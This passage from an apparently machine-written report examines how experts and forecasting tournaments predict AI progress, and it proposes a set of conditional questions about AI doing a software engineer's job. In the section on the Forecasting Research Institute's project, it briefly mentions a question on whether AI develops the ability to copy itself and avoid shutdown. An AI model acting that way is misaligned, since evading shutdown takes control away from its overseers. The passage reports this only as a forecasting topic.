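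But Grace and colleagues list other differences between the questions that have nothing to do with adoption. Only the researchers asked about tasks were told to assume no major disruption to science. Those asked about occupations first had to forecast dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Researchers may also have pictured physical work more readily when thinking about jobs than about tasks.

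Those hard cases were sometimes the respondents' own kind of work. Computing and mathematics was the largest group of "last" jobs, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Respondents to the 2023 survey also expected it to take 27 years for AI to have a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, but AI seems to have solved one in 2026, according to Todd. Respondents may therefore have given a late date for occupations partly because they underestimated what AI could do, which is a feasibility error.

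Grace and colleagues made a third estimate by asking researchers how far their own field had come towards human-level performance and extrapolating that rate of progress. The median estimate was 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. The occupations estimate therefore looks like the outlier, though human-level performance in one field is a lower bar than doing everything.

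The gap shows that rewording a question can shift a forecast by more than most experts differ from one another, but not how much of that shift comes from diffusion. A survey could investigate this by randomly splitting respondents into two groups, asking one when machines will be able to do a given job and the other when machines will actually do most of it. If the two groups gave nearly the same date, respondents would be mixing the two claims.

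Feasibility in these surveys also differs from a working demonstration. Grace and colleagues defined a feasible task as one that a machine could do if one of the best-resourced laboratories chose to build it, with a year to do so. When no laboratory chooses to build the machine, observation cannot settle whether the task was feasible.

In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* said that results from a 2024 edition were coming soon. The 2023 edition remains the latest with published results, so the 2047 and 2116 forecasts come from researchers who answered before most of the progress described in this report.

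### Two ways of dividing progress

*AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, both published in April 2025, are often presented as opposites. Both divide AI progress into stages, but they draw the lines between stages in different places.

The scenario's stages are levels of ability. An AI first matches an AI company's best programmers, then matches the best AI researchers, then far surpasses those researchers, and finally surpasses people at everything. Each stage speeds up the research that leads to the next. The definition of the first stage includes a cost claim, because the company must be able to run many copies of the AI on a small part of its computing power.

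Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish new AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Each has its own speed limits. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital needs evidence that a product is safe, and its staff must learn new ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades.

The stages in *AI 2027* up to superhuman research fall mostly within Narayanan and Kapoor's first stage. These stages don't depend on hospitals or law firms adopting AI quickly, because the AI company is the first to use its own systems. The strongest reply is that research has bottlenecks too, such as experiments that take time and computing power however good the AI is.

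In late 2025 the two sides published a joint article on what they agreed about, which makes it possible to sort the dispute by claim.

| Claim | What they share | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | AI will soon max out most existing benchmarks, but may still fail at everyday tasks | Whether AI that automates AI research would soon lead to AI far beyond people |
| Timing | Strong AGI may not arrive this decade | Whether AI transforms the world within about ten years or over several decades |
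| Cost | Neither side makes it a main point | Little |
| Diffusion | Until strong AGI exists, AI will spread like earlier technologies | Whether use inside AI companies could be enough to change everything |
| Builder | Little | *AI 2027* has one American company in front; Narayanan and Kapoor name no leader |

They use "strong AGI" to mean AI much more general and capable than today's. The two sides also agree that if someone developed and deployed it in the near future, it would not be a normal technology. This fits the pattern Cunningham described, in which people agree about the consequences but disagree about whether the AI will exist. Karger's economists, by contrast, mostly disagreed about the consequences. However, the condition both sides accepted includes deployment as well as development, so it assumes that diffusion has already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the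 delay to come from diffusion.

Near-term test scores are unlikely to settle the argument. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI also contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027* whose median date for AGI was then around 2031, with Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. They differ crucially on whether automating AI research would make AI's abilities surge. An AI company could see evidence of such a surge in the pace of its own research, years before anyone could measure the effect on growth or jobs.

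## How should a forecasting tournament ask for the parts?

Outsiders could recognise a surge like that more easily if forecasters had already said what they expected to see. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. The organisers have to choose the questions before they know which ones will matter. Since 2020, several projects have split big questions about technology into smaller ones, but none used the five claims.

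### Foretell: from scenarios to statistics

In 2020 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, ran a forecasting site called Foretell. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) started from three scenarios for 2025 that differed in whether US-China tensions rose and whether the American AI industry boomed. They left out a fourth combination, falling tensions and a declining industry, because experts thought it unlikely.

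They listed the trends that would lead to each scenario and chose statistics to represent each trend. For rising tensions they used trade between the two countries, one kind of work visa for Chinese citizens, American opinion of China, and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. Foretell's 1,000 or so registered forecasters, mostly graduate students, then predicted the statistics.

Page and colleagues compared each prediction with an extension of the past trend. For 2021 the crowd expected $505 billion of trade, $142 billion below the trend. Judging by how much past figures had varied, the plausible range was $156 billion wide, so the departure was 142 ÷ 156 = 0.9. The departures for the four statistics were 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, an average of about 0.6. Someone who thought trade mattered most could give it half the weight and get 0.8.

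These statistics are signs of a scenario, not parts of a compound claim that must all come true. A pandemic, for example, can make trade collapse even if relations are good. Page and colleagues also did not combine the trends into a figure for each scenario, because with so few statistics another layer of weights would have magnified the errors. The forecasts pointed towards the two scenarios with rising tensions but gave no probability for either, although Page and colleagues call the scenarios' relative likelihood the key question for policy.

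CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* covers the first 16 of these questions to resolve. The crowd was more accurate than the extended trends, but some questions had stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters could have seen part of the answer. CSET said it would close future questions sooner.

### Looking for the question that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute chose its questions by asking people what would change their minds. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. By the end of the project, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that by 2100 AI would wipe out humanity or cause a collapse from which humanity would never recover, while the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

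Over eight weeks, participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would shift their views the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' forecasts by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

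Separate questions showed where the two groups agreed. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Progress in many AI abilities and near-term economic effects did little to change either group's views. A tournament could therefore score feasibility, cost and diffusion perfectly and still do little to resolve a disagreement about extinction.

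McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe a more systematic search. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which events before 2100 would most change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a new estimate after each possible outcome. Eight question writers turned the interviews into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters each spent about a minute forecasting each one. Thirteen questions went on to a longer survey.

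The researchers ranked the questions by how much uncertainty each would remove. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance and a certain question a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Their expected log score for the catastrophe, where lower means less uncertainty, is 0.562 now and would average 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608 = 0.533 once they knew the answer. The question therefore removes about 5% of the uncertainty.

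McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters. The highest-scoring question overall, about AI causing large numbers of deaths without an effective response, removed 6.3% of the uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. The comparison favored their questions, since nobody had written the popular ones to predict extinction. The sample was tiny, so a single person with a strong opinion could raise a question's average. Until the questions resolve, nobody will know whether people change their minds as much as they said they would.

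### A monthly panel, and a percentage that wasn't a probability

The LEAP panel divides its questions by subject. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three monthly surveys, which covered general AI progress, AI's use in science, and its adoption and social effects. Later surveys covered AI research and, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, catastrophes and cybercrime.

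Separate questions distinguish AI capability from its effects. The survey on AI research, for example, asked about a coding benchmark and about the share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies who have a year's experience or less. The median expert expected that share to stay near its current 7% through 2040. But because the panel forecast the two separately, the forecasts don't show how much hiring would change if benchmark scores rose quickly.

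The first survey included the question mentioned in the previous section, which asked for expected shares of votes. The institute reported the answers as probabilities, and critics objected in November 2025 when it presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance.

The probability a panellist gives an outcome can differ greatly from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%, so they could honestly answer about 23% when asked for that share.

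The institute corrected its paper and its public summary, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress. It defended the question because votes can be counted, whereas nobody can objectively check which scenario came true. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but not to report the answers as the chances of each scenario. The correction also leaves unclear how respondents understood the question. At least one superforecaster said they had misread it, and others probably did too.

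It is better to ask for the probability that a majority will agree, as Forecasting Research did in the panel's later question about AGI. The answers are then real probabilities, and the organisers can still settle the question by counting votes.

### Linked pairs

In the paired conditional questions described earlier, Metaculus calls the condition the "parent" and the question that depends on it the "child". Metaculus points out that two people can give the same forecasts for both events but hold very different views of how they are connected, which the paired questions reveal. A gap between the two conditional forecasts doesn't prove that one event causes the other, since a third factor may drive both.

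The site later allowed child questions to have a date or a number as the answer. In one Metaculus example, forecasters predict when people will reach Mars if SpaceX reaches orbit, and when they will if it doesn't. This format suits technology forecasts, where a condition often affects when something happens more than whether it happens. Metaculus ran such pairs as a contest, the *Conditional Cup*, and added one a week for 14 months.

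### A question set for one job

An organiser can use these methods to combine the five claims, for example in the prediction that AI will do a remote software engineer's job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that officials should rethink their plans once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, but a whole job involves more than completing such projects. The thresholds below are illustrative, and an organiser would have to publish them before anyone made a forecast.

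The other questions depend on the feasibility test. Each spring a referee with no stake in any AI company collects 20 three-month assignments that remote engineers at 20 companies have just finished. Each assignment comes with the messages, fault reports and code that the engineer worked from. The AI gets the same access as the engineer, in a copy of the company's systems, and people playing the manager and colleagues answer its questions as they would an employee's. No one else may help. Senior engineers mark the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them, and the AI passes if at least 18 of its 20 results are acceptable.

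One pass isn't enough because many companies will try. An AI that does acceptable work 75% of the time has a 9% chance of scoring 18 or more. If ten such systems take the test, there is a 62% chance that at least one will pass. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a forecaster making the same point about a test of AI forecasting: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." The rules should require a second pass on 20 new assignments. This cuts the chance that any of the ten weak systems succeeds to 8%, while a system that does acceptable work 95% of the time still has an 85% chance of passing both rounds.

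| Claim | Question | What settles it | When it is void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Will any AI pass the test, twice, by the end of 2050? | Referee's report | The test ends without a successor |
| Timing | Will one have passed by the end of 2027, 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2040? | Referee's report | The test ends without a successor |
| Cost | If one passes by 2030, will the cheapest passing system in 2031 cost less than five times an engineer's pay, less than the same pay, and less than a tenth of it? | Referee's bill and official US pay figures | No pass by 2030 |
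| Availability | If one passes by 2030, will any American company be able to buy it by the end of 2031 without the maker's individual approval? | Referee tries to buy it | No pass by 2030 |
| Adoption | In 2032, will at least 5%, 25% and 50% of American companies with ten or more software engineers say that AI does all the work of at least one engineering post? | Survey of a random sample of 1,000 companies | Fewer than 300 replies |
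| Builder | Will an American company, a Chinese company or someone else have made the model in the first system to pass? | Referee's report | No pass by 2040 |
| Whole | Will one pass by 2030, cost less than an engineer in 2031, and at least 50% of companies say yes to the adoption question in 2032? | All of the above | Never, unless the test or the survey fails |

The referee works out the cost per acceptable result. Makers have to report how much computing they used, and the referee prices it at public rental rates on a date fixed in advance, then adds the wages of any human helpers. If the 20 assignments cost $600,000 and 18 are acceptable, each acceptable one costs about $33,000. At the average developer's pay that Lemire reported, three months of work costs $37,000, so the system would be cheaper than a person. Pricing the computing this way keeps cost separate from availability, because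 the referee can work out a system's cost even if its maker refuses to sell it.

The adoption question needs three answers from each forecaster: one if a system passes the test and is cheaper than an engineer, one if it passes but costs more, and one if no system passes by 2030. The tournament scores only the answer for the case that happens. The third answer matters because companies may give jobs to AI systems that would fail the test.

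The builder question needs a rule about who counts as the maker. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that start-ups' specialised forecasting systems are about six months ahead of general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. If the same happened in engineering, a start-up might pass first with software wrapped around another company's model. These rules credit whoever made the model, because a government worried about a rival state would want to know who that was.

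### More questions, fewer forecasts

McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters to spend 20 minutes on each question. At that rate, these seven questions would take more than two hours. People also tend to skip dull questions. On Metaculus, for example, the separate question on *Montezuma's Revenge* drew far fewer forecasters than the four-part question that includes it. McCaslin and colleagues found that experts were much less willing to forecast questions than to suggest them, so each question in their main survey got answers from only four to six experts. With so few answers, one careless or dishonest forecaster can easily move the median.

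An organiser could give each person a random selection of the questions, as McCaslin and colleagues did with their experts, or pay for complete sets of answers. AI forecasters may help more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses several AI models to forecast many outcomes every week, including conditional ones, "without fatiguing". Alexander says AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but he lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. Most of the cost, availability and adoption questions in the worked set are conditional, so an organiser should still have people forecast them.

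Adding more AI forecasts doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten best AI forecasters statistically tied with ten professionals, trailing by 0.26 points a question. A team of all 274 AI forecasters trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

Writing the questions also takes work. McCaslin and colleagues hoped language models could reduce that work, but Good Judgment, a forecasting company, got poor results when it asked four chatbots to draft questions about the war in Ukraine. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* says ChatGPT, for example, tended to draft questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia has a veto. Newer models may do better.

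### Ten questions, two pieces of evidence

If AI improves faster than most forecasters expect, one who predicted this will probably do well on the questions about the test, the dates, the price and adoption. Most of these successes will come from that one correct belief. For n questions whose scores have an average correlation of r, the average score is about as reliable as one from n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r] independent questions. With an average correlation of 0.5, the average score on ten questions is only about as reliable as one from 1.8 independent questions.

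The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it didn't measure how its questions on AI risk were linked, so it doesn't know how people would react in 2030 to learning several answers at once. McCaslin and colleagues addressed this by asking superforecasters about every combination of yes and no answers to four questions. Four questions have 16 combinations, but ten have 1,024, so this method works only for very small sets of questions.

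An organiser can instead give one total score for each target and judge forecasters on how many targets they got right. Asking the same seven questions about accountants, translators and lorry drivers would add more evidence than asking 21 more about engineers. Those targets would still be linked, because progress in AI affects all of them.

### Questions that never count and tests that wear out

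If no system passes by 2030, the questions about cost and availability are void, and nobody learns who was right. Choosing conditions that are likely to be met makes this less common. In their interviews, McCaslin and colleagues looked for events that the forecaster thought at least 10% likely. That threshold is low for a tournament, because about nine in ten questions with 10% conditions would be void. Asking for a forecast for each possible case, as the adoption question does, guarantees that one answer counts. The builder question doesn't need an early date, so it can stay open until 2040.

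Benchmarks have the opposite problem, because AI may pass them before the forecast is useful. The median LEAP expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) to be 33% at the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader pointed out that the model had solved five of the test's 15 problems. Each problem was therefore worth almost seven percentage points, so a little luck could make a forecast look badly wrong.

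Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks are often close to their maximum score within two years of release. They recommend tests with new questions every month and private sets that developers can't train on. The engineering test uses new work each year, which makes memorised answers useless, but its standard could drift because engineers will do more with AI's help by 2030 and reviewers may expect more. LEAP's definition of AGI avoids this by comparing AI with people's performance in 2025. The referee could have reviewers re-mark a few first-year assignments every spring to check that their standards haven't changed.

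### When the parts contradict the whole

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a system will pass by 2030, an 80% chance that it will be cheaper than an engineer if it does, and a 25% chance that half of companies will use AI for whole jobs if both happen. Together, these imply a 10% chance that all three happen. If the forecaster gives the bundled question 25%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong. A route the parts leave out can't explain the gap, because the bundled question requires exactly those three things.

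Many of McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters committed the conjunction fallacy described earlier. For example, someone who gives an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, can't put the overall chance of extinction at 1%, because 20% × 10% is 2%. The survey software checked for this and asked forecasters to revise. The researchers later contacted anyone whose answers were still inconsistent.

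An organiser should show forecasters both numbers without telling them which to change. An organiser who automatically replaced the 25% with the 10% would be assuming that the parts are more accurate, and the experiments on splitting don't support that.

### Why keep one bundled question

Decision-makers often need the chance that several things will happen together, and they can't work it out from separate forecasts. For example, a government deciding whether to retrain programmers would want to know the chance that AI will pass the engineering test and that half of companies will use AI for whole jobs. If forecasters give the first a 60% chance and the second a 50% chance, the chance of both could be anything from 10% to 50%.

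Page and colleagues make a similar argument about their scenarios, each of which calls for a different policy. For example, an AI industry that works remotely across borders changes what export controls and immigration rules can achieve. A policy that works in every scenario costs more, so officials should hedge less as one scenario becomes more likely. To judge how much to hedge, they need the probability of the whole scenario.

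A bundled question also lets people forecast without accepting the organiser's way of splitting it. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* suggests borrowing someone else's breakdown of a question and filling in your own probabilities, which can show where two people differ. But the breakdown may not suit everyone. In the adversarial collaboration, the questions that mattered most to the worried group were mostly different from those that mattered to the sceptics.

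Keeping the bundled question means asking forecasters for one more answer. The organiser should score it separately, because the log scores of the parts already cover the same events and adding its score to theirs would count those events twice.

Writing scenarios provides a further check, since forecasters have to describe how the parts fit together. Someone might expect a system that passes in 2029, costs a tenth of an engineer's pay and has almost no users in 2032. In a scenario, they would have to explain why so few companies used it during those three years. They may have a good answer, such as a law that makes firms liable for faulty software. If they don't, they should reconsider the price or the adoption forecast.
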